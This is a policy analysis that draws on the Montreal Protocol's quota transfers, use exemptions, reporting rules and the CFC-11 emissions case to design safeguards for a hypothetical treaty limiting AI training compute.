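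Developing countries could not take part in transfers at first. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Transfer of Production Rights Under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol* (1993) concluded that they would not receive production rights until their own limits began in 1999. A country without a limit does not need extra quota, and any quota it gave away would raise another country's limit with no matching cut elsewhere. A compute treaty that delayed limits for some countries would need the same restriction.

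Consumption quotas are much harder to transfer. Paragraph 5 bis of Article 2 allows transfers only between developed countries and only for HCFCs. In UNEP's text, the country giving up the quota must have used no more than 0.25 kg of CFCs per person in 1989. Some published copies apply this test to the receiver instead, so anyone borrowing the clause should check the authentic text. The difference matters because part of each HCFC quota came from past CFC use. A test on the giver stops heavy CFC users from transferring that part, while a test on the receiver stops them from receiving more.

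The European Union has a broader arrangement under Article 2(8), which lets the members of a regional economic organization meet their consumption limits jointly, so one member can use more if others use less. The organization and all its members must be Parties, and they must inform the secretariat of the arrangement before the cut it covers takes effect. For HFCs, members can also pool their production limits. For older chemicals, each member state kept its own production limit, so a shift of production from one to another counted as a transfer between Parties. The European Union (2009) later defined industrial rationalization to include transfers between producers in a single member state.

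A transfer can increase world production even when both countries obey the treaty and stay within their combined limit. Suppose a country may make 100 tonnes but makes only 60. If it transfers its unused allowance of 40 tonnes to another country that uses it, and continues to make 60 itself, the world makes 40 tonnes more than it otherwise would.

The United States closed this gap for its own trades. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability of production allowances in addition to* required an American company buying quota abroad to get a signed document from the seller's embassy. The document had to confirm that the seller's government had lowered its national limit to the smallest of three figures, minus the amount transferred: the treaty limit, its domestic legal limit, or its average actual production over the previous three years. In the example, the new limit would be 60 − 40 =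 20 tonnes, so the seller would have to make a real cut. A US statute reproduced by FindLaw likewise requires the government to lower the American limit when it transfers allowances abroad. The EPA could also block a company's sale of quota abroad if it might cause economic hardship, affect trade or harm the environment.

### How many transfers took place

The best record comes from EPA figures that Mullins published. They cover trades by American companies until most of the chemicals reached their phase-out date.

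| Year | Trades between US companies | Tonnes | Trades with other countries | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 4 | 1,152 | none listed | none listed |
| 1990 | 15 | 1,017 | none listed | none listed |
| 1991 | 48 | 80,707 | none listed | none listed |
| 1992 | 171 | 73,355 | 1 | 541 |
| 1993 | 123 | 67,264 | 4 | 11,695 |
| 1994 | 138 | 56,657 | 9 | 13,452 |
| 1995 | 62 | 40,933 | 6 | 10,329 |
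| Total | 561 | 321,085 | 20 | 36,016 |

The average international trade was 1,800 tonnes. From 1992 to 1995, American companies traded nearly seven times as much with one another as with companies abroad. Elsewhere, Mullins gives a different total, about 40 international trades and 45,000 tonnes between 1989 and 1995, and doesn't explain the difference. Companies in the European Union traded between 20,000 and 40,000 tonnes in 1992 and 1993, much of it between member states.

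Official records are worse, because by January 1994 the treaty's secretariat had received no notifications of transfers, although American companies had made five international trades in the previous two years and European companies had made others. Mullins reports that the secretariat did not consider this very important, because countries had kept within their limits. The lack of notifications is still a weakness, because if a country with a limit of 100 tonnes reports making 110, nobody can tell whether it broke the limit or received a transfer unless someone recorded the transfer.

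Trading in allowances with other countries ended in the United States in January 1996 for everything except methyl bromide, a pesticide. The treaty still allows transfers between countries, but it is hard to say how much countries use this option. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) has sixteen annexes, on subjects such as feedstock, destroyed chemicals and stockpiles, but none on transfers.

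Dow Chemical provides the clearest example of a transfer that saved money. When demand for the solvent methyl chloroform declined, Dow closed its Canadian production and moved 4,500 tonnes of production to the United States. Making more there and shipping it to Canada cost less than running two underused plants. Dow stopped making the solvent in the United States at the end of 1993, so the transfer seems to have helped it end production in stages.

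Estimates of the total savings are much weaker. *Market Mechanisms & Global Climate Change* (1998), by Petsonk and two colleagues at the Environmental Defense Fund, which advocated emissions trading, puts them at up to 30% for the American trading system. That figure covers both domestic and international trades, and most of any saving probably came from domestic trades, which were far larger. Mullins credits the system with lowering administrative costs and letting companies choose when to stop production, but gives no figure for savings. Transfers were cheap to arrange because only a few large producers took part.

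### What pooling does to a compute limit

Suppose ten countries each have a yearly quota of 10,000 chip-years, so none can do a run of 16,000 chip-years. If one of them transfers 6,000 chip-years to another, the receiver can do the run. If all ten pool their quotas, they can do six such runs. The total stays at 100,000 chip-years in both cases, so these transfers would all pass the Montreal Protocol's test.

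The EPA's 1% deduction would make no difference here. A treaty would have to cancel more than 40% of each transfer to keep two of the countries from reaching 16,000 chip-years, and a third country could easily make up the shortfall.

Petsonk discusses a similar objection to emissions trading, that companies might use purchased allowances to pollute heavily in one place. The objection doesn't apply to greenhouse gases, because they mix evenly in the atmosphere, but it does apply to pollutants that do local damage. It would also apply to compute if the danger came from single large runs.

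Sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, is a pollutant whose location matters. The 1994 Oslo Protocol on sulphur in Europe allowed two countries to meet their limits jointly, but only if the other Parties agreed. Mullins describes draft rules that would have required a consensus for each deal and limited how much extra acid could fall on third countries. The Parties spent several years on these rules, and by 1997 no trades had taken place, an example of how too much control can prevent transfers.

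The Montreal Protocol's stricter treatment of consumption offers a better starting point. Suppose a compute treaty allowed countries to transfer production quotas but not consumption quotas. A country with 10,000 chip-years of each could receive another 6,000 of production quota and run 16,000 chip-years in its data centres. Its own developers could still use only 10,000, and the other 6,000 would have to serve customers in other countries. A country could also close an inefficient data centre and have its developers' work done abroad, which would permit savings like Dow's without giving any country's developers a larger budget.

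Countries could get round this without transferring any quota, so restricting transfers would not stop them. Developers in two countries could train one model together, with each country counting 8,000 chip-years against its own consumption quota. A single country could also start a run in the autumn and finish it in the spring, using 8,000 chip-years from each year's quota.

### Safeguards

A limit on what one country may receive would work like the original 10% and 15% margins. If a country could exceed its own quota by at most 15%, one with 10,000 chip-years could reach only 11,500, but one with 14,000 could reach 16,100, enough for a large run. Country A could receive 900,000 chip-years, enough for another 56 large runs. The limit would also weaken as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient in a year, each of the ten countries could match such a run alone unless its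 quota had fallen too.

A separate cap on each run is the only safeguard that also covers joint projects and runs that span two years. If the cap were 10^25 FLOP, or about 320 chip-years, the ten countries could together do a little over 300 runs of that size, whether one of them held all the quota or each kept its own. Transfers would then do little harm, and governments could allow them for the same reasons they allowed transfers of CFC quotas. The cap would have to count all the computing behind a model, as Aguirre's does, and inspectors would have to recognize a run split between countries, which is harder than checking a transfer.

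Approval would let someone check a transfer before it took effect. Under the Protocol, countries only have to notify the secretariat, which worked tolerably because an unreported transfer of CFCs did no extra damage. With compute, the receiver could finish a training run before anyone found the unreported transfer in the yearly accounts. An approving body could ask which runs the extra quota would support and refuse the transfer if one was too large. Small transfers could go through automatically. The MIRI draft's inspectors, who would approve each run above 10^22 FLOP, could also approve transfers.

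If the ten countries formed an economic union, the Protocol's rule on joint fulfilment would let them share 100,000 chip-years of consumption by sending one notice to the secretariat. A compute treaty that allowed this would need a separate condition, such as treating the union as a single country when applying limits on transfers.

The treaty should also forbid countries from saving unused quota, as the Protocol does. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits allowed saving, and Petsonk reports that power plants cut emissions by 35% more than the law required, partly to build a reserve. With compute, however, if one of the ten countries saved its quota for a year, it would have 20,000 chip-years the next. Better algorithms would also let it do more with the chip-years it had saved.

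The American rule against selling unused quota would need to change, because it uses average output over three years, which made sense when production was fairly steady. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year before the treaty began, B's three-year average would be only 1.04 million chip-years, even though its current use was 2 million. Selling 100,000 chip-years would cut its limit to 940,000, so B would not sell. Using only the latest year's figure would avoid this.

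### Tradable permits for AI training

Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026) proposes a market in compute permits. A regulator would decide which training runs are "high-stakes", partly by how much compute they use, and cap the total compute for those runs in a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute they used and could trade them. Inspectors would carry out random audits, and penalties would rise for repeated or serious breaches.

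He would also weight permit requirements by risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute, which would give companies a financial reason to invest in safety. Governments could auction the permits and spend some of the money on auditors and testing facilities in poorer countries.

Christoph points to the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first and prices crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%. He acknowledges that compute is not itself a harm, that developers might split runs to stay below the threshold, and that governments could misuse the monitoring to watch private companies, but he argues that an imperfect price is better than none.

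Splitting is a more serious problem for his scheme than for a national compute budget, because a run kept below the threshold would need no permits but would still count towards a country's budget. The risk weighting could also undo the cap. If the regulator issued permits for 6 million chip-years and safeguards halved the permits developers needed per chip-year, developers could use 12 million. To keep the cap, the regulator would have to issue fewer permits as safeguards improved, and companies would object that they were being punished for good behaviour.

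The main difficulty with trading is that the companies most likely to buy permits are probably the ones whose runs governments worry about most. Christoph wants trading to move compute to its "highest-value uses", and for a company trying to build the best model, that use is probably a very large run. Random audits also work better for carbon than for compute. A factory that gets caught can make up for its excess emissions the following year, but an auditor who discovers a forbidden run afterwards can't undo the training, and someone may already have copied the model.

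Combining trading with a per-run cap would address much of this and could also make some national quotas easier to accept. Under the equal share per person considered earlier, A would get 1,725,000 chip-years but uses 6 million. B would get 3,750,000 more than it uses and C 525,000 more. These surpluses add up to A's shortfall, so A could buy them all and continue as before. At $1,000 per chip-year, it would pay B $3.75 billion a year and C $525 million.

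Such payments would give B and C a strong reason to join but would not change total compute. A would also depend each year on B's willingness to sell, and if B saw A as a rival, it might keep the chip-years or charge far more for them.

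## Deciding which uses to exempt

While a quota is above zero, a government can protect a use by giving it a larger share. That stops working once the limit reaches zero, so the Montreal Protocol's exemptions mattered most after a ban. The Parties agreed on a strict exemption for CFCs and most other chemicals in 1992, and on a looser one for the pesticide methyl bromide in 1997. The amounts allowed under both fell to almost nothing within about twenty years. A separate exclusion, for treating traded goods against pests, has no limit or end date, and factories still make almost 9,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year under it.

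### Essential uses

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25* contains the strict test. A use is "essential" only if it meets two conditions:

- It is necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", which includes cultural and intellectual life.
- There is no alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

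Even when a use meets both conditions, new production is allowed only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing stocks are too small or too impure to meet the need.

A government nominates a use for exemption at least nine months before the Meeting of the Parties (six for halons). The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) then recommends how much of the chemical the use needs and for how long. It also looks for existing stocks and ways to cut emissions and bring in alternatives sooner. Its report is due three months before the meeting, where the Parties authorize a fixed number of tonnes for a stated year. In later reports, the panel also has to consider which accepted uses should no longer be exempt.

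The condition on stocks can be hard to meet. TEAP's halon experts found in 1993 and 1994 that no nomination met it, because enough banked or recycled halon was available (TEAP, 2026).

CFCs made up nearly all the tonnage that the Parties later authorized, mostly for asthma inhalers, where the gas propels the medicine into the lungs. Patients could not go without inhalers, and changing the propellant meant testing the product and getting it approved again. The figures below come from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*.

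| Year | CFCs authorized for essential uses (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 |
| 2000 | 8,367 |
| 2004 | 7,720 |
| 2005 | 3,321 |
| 2006 | 2,039 |
| 2009 | 682 |
| 2010 | 2,488 |
| 2015 | 258 |

The exemption was small from the start. Over the twenty years it totaled about 101,000 tonnes, or 39% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the European Community used in 1986 alone.

The yearly amount stayed around 7,000 tonnes from 2001 to 2004, then fell by more than half in 2005. In November 2003 the Parties had agreed that, from their 2005 meeting onwards, they would authorize no more CFCs for any country without a plan to phase out CFC inhalers whose only active ingredient was salbutamol, a common asthma drug. The deadline probably helped, but new CFC-free inhalers were also reaching pharmacies and would have reduced demand anyway.

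The Parties had also made companies work towards ending their own exemptions. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008), governments had to ask applicants to show that they were researching alternatives and teaching doctors and patients about them. Companies could keep no more than a year's supply of CFCs. The Parties also asked health regulators to speed up their reviews of CFC-free treatments.

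The amount rose in 2010 because the CFC ban took effect in developing countries that year, which made them eligible for exemptions. Two years earlier, the treaty's secretariat had reviewed the old decisions to extend them to these countries and found that some deadlines had already passed. Counting deadlines from the start of each country's own ban would have avoided the problem.

By 2014 only China, with 235 tonnes, and Russia, with 212, still had exemptions for CFC inhalers. Exemptions for other CFC uses brought that year's total to 532 tonnes. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/2* records the Parties' concern that Russia was late converting its production, and their relief that it did not plan to apply again. The Parties authorized no CFCs after 2015. In the United States, every former essential use has moved to alternatives, according to EPA's *Exemptions for Essential Uses of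 Chlorofluorocarbons for Metered-Dose Inhalers*.

### Critical uses of methyl bromide

Farmers inject methyl bromide into the soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds. Between 50% and 95% of it eventually escapes into the air, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. In 1997 the Parties brought the ban for developed countries forward from 2010 to 2005 and set the terms for exemptions at the same meeting. They may have accepted loose terms partly to get agreement on the earlier date. American law had set a ban for 2001, but Congress postponed it in 1998 to match the treaty.

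Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, a use is "critical" if "the nominating Party determines" that losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and that the user has no feasible alternative suited to the crop and circumstances. The country seeking the exemption therefore judges its own need, which it can base on harm to a market. The panel can check the claim about alternatives, the available stocks and the research effort, but it does not review the claim of market disruption, as EPA noted in its 2004 rule. The Parties still decide how many tonnes to allow.

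The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* lists the uses that eleven countries had agreed for 2005. American uses account for 8,942 tonnes, about two thirds of the total, including 2,865 tonnes for tomatoes, 1,834 for strawberry fruit, 207 for turfgrass and 0.9 for smokehouse ham. Turfgrass would have had little chance of passing the test for essential uses.

EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* gives the amounts that the United States requested and received, as percentages of its baseline.

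| Year | Requested | Authorized | Authorized as a share of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% | 37% | 95% |
| 2006 | 35% | 32% | 91% |
| 2007 | 29% | 26% | 90% |
| 2008 | 23% | 21% | 91% |
| 2009 | 19.5% | 16.7% | 86% |
| 2010 | 13.4% | 12.7% | 95% |
| 2011 | 9.4% | 8.1% | 86% |
| 2012 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 87% |
| 2013 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 88% |

The Parties cut each request by only 5% to 14%, so most of the decline came from the United States asking for less. The prospect of a review probably held down some requests, but growers also found other methods. According to EPA's *List of Critical Uses*, golf courses and producers of turf, ginger, tobacco and pistachios dropped off the list. Over the nine years, the country still received permission to use a total of 1.6 times its yearly baseline of the banned chemical.

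Gareau (2015), in *Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide*, blames such delays on letting profit and politics outweigh precaution. The size of the first American exemption supports him. It covered more than a third of the baseline, whereas the CFC exemption of 1996 equalled less than 2% of the world's reported output of the two main CFCs in 1987. But the looser test did not slow the decline. The American amount fell by 94% in its first eight years, compared with 44% for CFCs over the same length of time. Countries submitted their last nomination in 2025 and none in 2026, according to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026).

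### The dispute over stockpiles

Countries were supposed to use existing stocks of methyl bromide before making more. At a special meeting in March 2004, the United States proposed using 9,446 tonnes in 2005 but producing or importing only 7,659. The other 1,787 would come from stocks that the country itself "has determined to be available", according to its draft decision (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Annex III*).

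The Parties accepted the production figure but agreed to only 8,942 tonnes of use, which left 1,283 tonnes to come from stocks. The final text described these as stocks that the country "has recognized to be available", which was hardly stricter than the American wording. A government could allow new production while companies held methyl bromide in warehouses, as long as it judged those stocks unavailable.

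UNEP records that the Parties later reaffirmed the condition on stocks and asked the panel to publish each applicant's holdings every year. Other countries could then see how much an applicant already had, but the applicant still decided how much of that was available.

In its draft, the United States had also requested three years of exemptions at once, with the 2007 amount 11% below the 2005 amount. The Parties granted exemptions only for 2005 at that meeting. They later authorized 30% less for 2007 than for 2005.

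### Exemptions without an end date

Governments often require exporters or importers to fumigate logs, fruit and grain so that pests don't travel with them. The Protocol's limits don't cover methyl bromide used for these quarantine and pre-shipment treatments. A country doesn't have to nominate these uses, the panel doesn't set a quantity, and the exemption doesn't expire.

Factories made 8,935 tonnes for these purposes in 2024, up from 8,026 in 2023. TEAP reports that the concentration of methyl bromide in the air has stopped falling and is unlikely to fall further unless these emissions, or unknown ones, come down. Yet there are alternatives for most pre-shipment uses, which account for about 35% of the total, according to TEAP's *Progress of work and emerging issues* (2025). New Zealand cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 by treating logs with another gas, stripping their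 bark, and using less methyl bromide in each fumigation. Fumigators there also began capturing the gas to reduce emissions, which raised the cost of using it and made stripping the bark competitive. (Some of the fumigation simply moved to India.)

Because quarantine use has no limit, the definition of quarantine matters a great deal. Only the United States counts soil treatment for nursery plants as quarantine, and this treatment accounted for up to 1,476 tonnes in 2009. Other countries treated it as an ordinary use and phased it out. The American amount seems to have fallen since, but the panel has no accurate data on it.

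Laboratory uses also have a standing exemption that covers all countries, so governments don't have to nominate each laboratory. The Parties have narrowed it by removing particular uses. American suppliers report to the government every quarter how much methyl bromide they sell to laboratories.

An exemption that has closed may have to reopen. Aircraft use a halon to put out cargo hold fires, and existing stocks will probably run out in 2035, give or take four years. Last year the International Civil Aviation Organization dropped its rule against using the halon in the holds of completely new aircraft designs, so airlines may need it for more than 50 years. The panel warns that countries could not estimate their yearly needs for an exemption nomination, because airlines have aircraft serviced all over the world.

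The table compares the four exemptions.

| Exemption | Who judges the need | Fixed quantity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential uses | The Parties, advised by the panel | Yes | No CFCs authorized after 2015 |
| Critical uses | The nominating country, with a partial review by the panel | Yes | Last nomination in 2025 |
| Quarantine and pre-shipment | Each country | No | 8,935 tonnes made in 2024 |
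| Laboratory uses | The Parties, for all laboratories at once | No | Continues, with some uses removed |

Under both exemptions that ended, a country had to reapply when its permission expired, and it got nothing without a new decision. The stricter test for essential uses mainly kept the starting amount small. The quarantine exemption ends only if governments agree to change the rule, and the governments that use the most have little reason to agree.

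### What an exemption would mean for compute

Exemptions would be mostly unnecessary if a compute budget left countries substantial quotas. If a country could use 3 million chip-years a year, its government could reserve 50,000 for hospitals and let other developers share the rest. Governments would ask for exemptions if budgets came close to zero, or if a treaty banned runs above a certain size.

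If A's exemption began at 37% of its baseline, as the American one did, it would cover 2.2 million chip-years, or about 140 runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If budgets also fell by two thirds a year to offset better algorithms, then after one year the exemption would be larger than A's entire regular budget.

If the exemption then shrank as fast as the American one, to 2.2% of the baseline in its ninth year, A would have 132,000 chip-years left. But if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, they would do the work of about 870 million chip-years today, nearly 400 times the original exemption. The treaty would have to set exemptions in effective compute. Otherwise, the Parties would approve more effective compute every year while believing they were cutting the exemption.

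The American procedure for methyl bromide would also be too slow, since each round of applications and reviews took three years. At the same rate of progress, an amount of compute that seemed right when a company applied would do 27 times as much work by the time the company could use it.

### Whether "essential" means anything for AI

Because an inhaler does only one job, a reviewer could estimate how much CFC a country needed for inhalers from the number of patients, the doses they took and the size of each can. Reviewers have no similar way to calculate how many FLOP medicine needs.

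A company could honestly say that a more capable general model would help doctors, but the same model would also write software and advertising, and perhaps help someone attack a computer network. If helping doctors were enough to make a training run essential, almost any large run would qualify. Reviewers could approve only runs that produce models useful for little beyond the exempted purpose, such as a weather model trained entirely on weather data. That would help, though a narrow model can still be dangerous. A model trained only on proteins might help someone design a toxin.

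The condition on alternatives is hard to apply for a different reason. Almost any AI task has a somewhat worse alternative, such as a smaller model, an existing one or access to one abroad. Every applicant would pass if any loss of quality ruled out an alternative, since a larger model would probably do slightly better, but hardly anyone would pass if a somewhat worse model counted. Applicants would have to state the task and the performance it requires in advance, then show that permitted models fall short. Waiting might also be an alternative, since the same task should need far less compute in a year. Waiting would be reasonable for most companies but unwelcome to a hospital with a treatment in mind.

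The test for critical uses would be far worse, because every leading developer could qualify. A company that can't train its next model will probably lose customers to one that can, and its own government would decide whether that was a significant disruption.

The condition on stocks would suit compute better, with existing models as the stock. Before approving a new training run, reviewers would ask whether any existing model could already do the job. Unlike methyl bromide, a model is not used up and can serve any number of users, so one good medical model could make many later exemptions unnecessary. However, the dispute over what counts as available would return. A company in country A might refuse to serve customers in country B, or B might not trust it with patients' records. A treaty could count a model as available only if its owner had offered access on published terms, and let the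 panel judge whether the owner had done so.

Academic research and safety testing are two likely candidates for exemption. A thousand university groups using 10 chip-years each would together need 10,000 chip-years, less than one large training run, so something like the Protocol's laboratory exemption could cover them if groups could not pool their shares. Safety testing is harder to judge, because a developer might say it has to train a dangerous model to learn how to make such models safe.

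The Protocol's emergency exemption could also be adapted to compute on a small scale. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a country can use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency by notifying the secretariat, and the panel reviews the use afterwards. Twenty tonnes is about 0.2% of what the Parties agreed for American critical uses in 2005. The same share of A's 2.2 million chip-years would be about 5,000 chip-years, too little for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP but enough for fifteen runs of 10^25. Because the review comes afterwards, the allowance would have to stay well below what a run that worries governments would need.

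### Reviewing nominations without seeing secrets

Drug companies reported on their research in confidence to their own governments, which then nominated a quantity to the secretariat. This protects secrets, but it relies on governments to challenge their own companies. A government that regards its AI companies as a national asset may not challenge them very hard.

An international panel would need experts who understand large training runs, and most of these experts work for the applicants or their rivals. Members of the methyl bromide committee publish declarations of interest. One co-chair, Ian Porter, declared that he had led research on alternatives to the chemical, according to UNEP. Such declarations help readers spot bias, but a reviewer would still remember a rival's training method. Even the number of FLOP that a company requests for a given result would show competitors how efficient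 its algorithms are.

Canada's recent request for approval of a patented way to destroy refrigerants with steam plasma suggests a partial solution. Canada gave the panel both confidential and public information. According to TEAP, the submission mentioned tests on more than 60 compounds but lacked data for some types of chemical. The panel recommended approval only for the groups it had data on. Under a similar rule for compute, a developer could keep its secrets but would get no exemption for anything it had not shown to the reviewers.

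The reviewers could be public employees who read the plans at the developer's offices and leave with only a maximum number of FLOP and a short explanation. A and B could each appoint some of them. Other countries would still have to trust the reviewers, but the code and training data would stay with the developer.

Few governments would open a weapons laboratory to reviewers from a rival, so governments would probably ask for a separate national security category without any review. That category could become the compute equivalent of the Protocol's quarantine exemption. If A moved 10% of its training into it, A would free 600,000 chip-years for other work, enough for 37 large runs, and nothing would stop it from moving more. Counting security work against the ordinary quota would be safer, because each government could then decide in secret how to use its chip-years but could not add to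 them.

Exemptions could also come out of a common reserve. If A, B and C set aside 2% of their combined 8.05 million chip-years, they would have 161,000 to give out, enough for ten large runs. Each exemption would leave less for the other applicants, giving them a reason to question weak claims.

### Keeping an exempted cluster to its purpose

Someone has to check that a company with an exemption uses the compute as promised. American buyers of methyl bromide certify on a form that it is for a permitted purpose, but they don't have to send the form to the government. TEAP reports that recent surveys have found the chemical in use in sectors with no permission or exemption.

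Suppose A gets an exemption for 32,000 chips to do one run of 16,000 chip-years in a year. The run would take up half the chips' time, leaving enough for a second run of the same size. An exemption should therefore cover a particular run, with a maximum number of FLOP and a list of the data it may use. Inspectors should also account for all the chips' working time. The classifiers that distinguish training from inference would help little here, since medical training and other training probably look much alike in their power use and network traffic.

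A model trained under an exemption also has to stay limited to the exempted purpose after the run ends. An inhaler eventually runs out, but a company can keep a model and train it further for another purpose. Another 10^23 FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft would allow for further training, takes only about three chip-years. The exemption would have to require the company to keep the model's files in a declared facility, get approval for any further training, and delete the files when the exempted work is over.

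## Checking what countries report

The Montreal Protocol's quotas depend on governments' own reports. No international inspectorate routinely visits chemical plants to check their output against those reports. But most of the chemicals end up in the air, where scientists can measure them, and in the past decade they have twice measured far more than the reports implied. A training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, so a compute treaty would need another way to catch false reports.

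### Reports and licences

Under Article 7, each Party sends the secretariat its figures for a calendar year within nine months of the year's end. Under UNEP's instructions, countries report the tonnes of each chemical they produced, imported, exported, destroyed or used as feedstock. They must enter a zero instead of leaving a required cell blank, so the secretariat can tell "none" from "not counted".

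Trade figures can be cross-checked. If one country reports sending 500 tonnes to a neighbour and the neighbour reports receiving 300, either someone made a mistake or 200 tonnes went missing on the way. But Article 7 of the treaty does not oblige exporters to name the destination, although the Parties have asked them to in later decisions, and importers name their suppliers only if they want to. Chemicals sold in the country that made them have no second figure to check against.

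Article 4B, which the Parties added in 1997, requires each country to license imports and exports of controlled substances, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. Customs officers can then ask to see a licence, and the government can keep a running count of imports instead of waiting for the annual figures. But the article doesn't require exporting countries to check whether the importing country has licensed a shipment, and it doesn't cover sales within a country.

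### Smuggling in the 1990s

Developed countries banned CFCs in January 1996, while factories in developing countries could legally make them for another fourteen years. Millions of older American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. The American tax on CFC-12 exceeded $11 a kilogram by 1995, so smugglers could undercut legal sellers even before the ban.

Estimates of the illegal CFC trade in the mid-1990s range from about 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year, or 2% to 5% of the reported world output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1987. The estimates are rough because nobody could count the cylinders that got past customs. Much of the smuggled supply came from Russia, which missed the 1996 deadline.

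Smugglers exploited the accounting rules. Recycled CFCs do not count towards a country's consumption, and new CFC-12 looks the same as well-cleaned old CFC-12, so an importer could label new CFC-12 as recycled. A shipper could also declare that a cargo was only passing through on its way to a country where CFCs were still legal, then sell it at the port. Both tricks worked because countries had different phase-out dates. If every country had stopped at the same time, any new cylinder would have been illegal everywhere.

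A compute treaty that gave country C a later deadline would create the same price gap. Chips that C could lawfully buy would be worth more to developers in A, who could use them over the internet without smuggling them. Where buyers want the hardware itself, smuggling has already begun. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes documented cases of chips reaching restricted buyers through third countries despite American export controls. If 2% to 5% of A's compute went missing, as with CFCs, the missing compute would be enough for 7 to 18 large runs a year.

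### The missing CFC-11

Scientists can estimate the world's emissions of CFC-11 from how fast its concentration in the atmosphere falls. The gas lasts about 57 years on average, so if nobody released any, the concentration would drop by about 1.7% a year. From 2002 to 2012 it dropped by 0.85% a year, so new emissions were replacing about half of what the stratosphere destroyed. This was expected because old insulating foam leaks CFC-11 for decades. As the foam emptied, the concentration should have fallen faster.

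The decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the concentration fell by only about 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. The paper calculates that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016. That is an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

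Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11, because other causes didn't fully explain the evidence. Simulations suggested that changes in stratospheric circulation, which could slow the destruction of CFC-11, might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But they couldn't explain the growing difference between the hemispheres. Concentrations are slightly higher in the north, where most emissions come from, and that difference had grown by 50%. Demolition of old buildings could have explained the increase only if foam was releasing its gas at twice the rate of fifteen years earlier, and emissions from the United States, which has a lot of old foam, had fallen.

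Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also pointed to eastern Asia as a possible source of the CFC-11 emissions. Air from Asia reaches the observatory in autumn. Two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts had risen and fallen together there every autumn since 2009. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source in *Nature* in 2019, using measurements from stations much closer to it, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They combined these with weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution travel, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase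 from eastern China was roughly half the global rise. Nobody has located the other half, partly because few stations are close enough to other industrial regions.

Atmospheric measurements could not show which industry was responsible for the new CFC emissions, according to University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. The Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants. China promised a crackdown, according to The Independent's *Emissions of ozone-killing chemical back in decline, study says*, and carried out a nationwide enforcement campaign.

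The crackdown on factories seems to have worked. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the global monitoring networks, reported that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (give or take about 6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. Eastern China's emissions dropped to about 5,000 tonnes, slightly below their level before the increase. The fall also supports the theory of illegal production, since the crackdown would have done little to reduce leaks from buildings.

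*More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) cites estimates that the unexpected emissions totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes from 2012 to 2019. Another 146,000 to 1,320,000 tonnes went into foam, where most of it remains. The low ends of the two ranges add up to 266,000 tonnes, more than all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 the European Community used in 1986. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how much the factories made.

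About five years passed between the start of the increase and the paper that reported it. Any lasting damage to the ozone layer is probably small, because the layer responds to decades of emissions and the extra emissions stopped. A forbidden training run takes months, so with a similar delay it would finish years before anyone reported it, and the resulting model could be copied.

### A plant that everyone knows about

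HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required countries to destroy it "to the extent practicable". *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* reports measured emissions of 17,200 tonnes in 2019 and 16,500 in 2020, each with an uncertainty of 800. That is about eight times what scientists expected given companies' and governments' pledges to destroy the gas.

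The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Montreal Protocol* (2024), a campaign briefing, attributes up to half of the gap in 2015–2022 to emissions from China. Those emissions fell after 2019 but stayed higher than expected. Investigators have also found under-reporting in Europe, which may account for some of the gap.

Unlike the illegal CFC-11 producers, these plants are legal and governments know where they are, but it is hard to find out what happens inside them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12*, which the Parties adopted in 2024, revised the reporting forms. A country must now list each plant's emissions, but it can choose whether to report the amounts that the plant generated, captured and destroyed. Suppose a plant generates 1,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, burns 99% of it and reports emissions of 10 tonnes. If the incinerator breaks down for a month, the true figure is about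 92 tonnes, but a reader who sees only the reported 10 cannot check it. The treaty's technology panel has had similar trouble explaining the gap because companies treat their production data as confidential.

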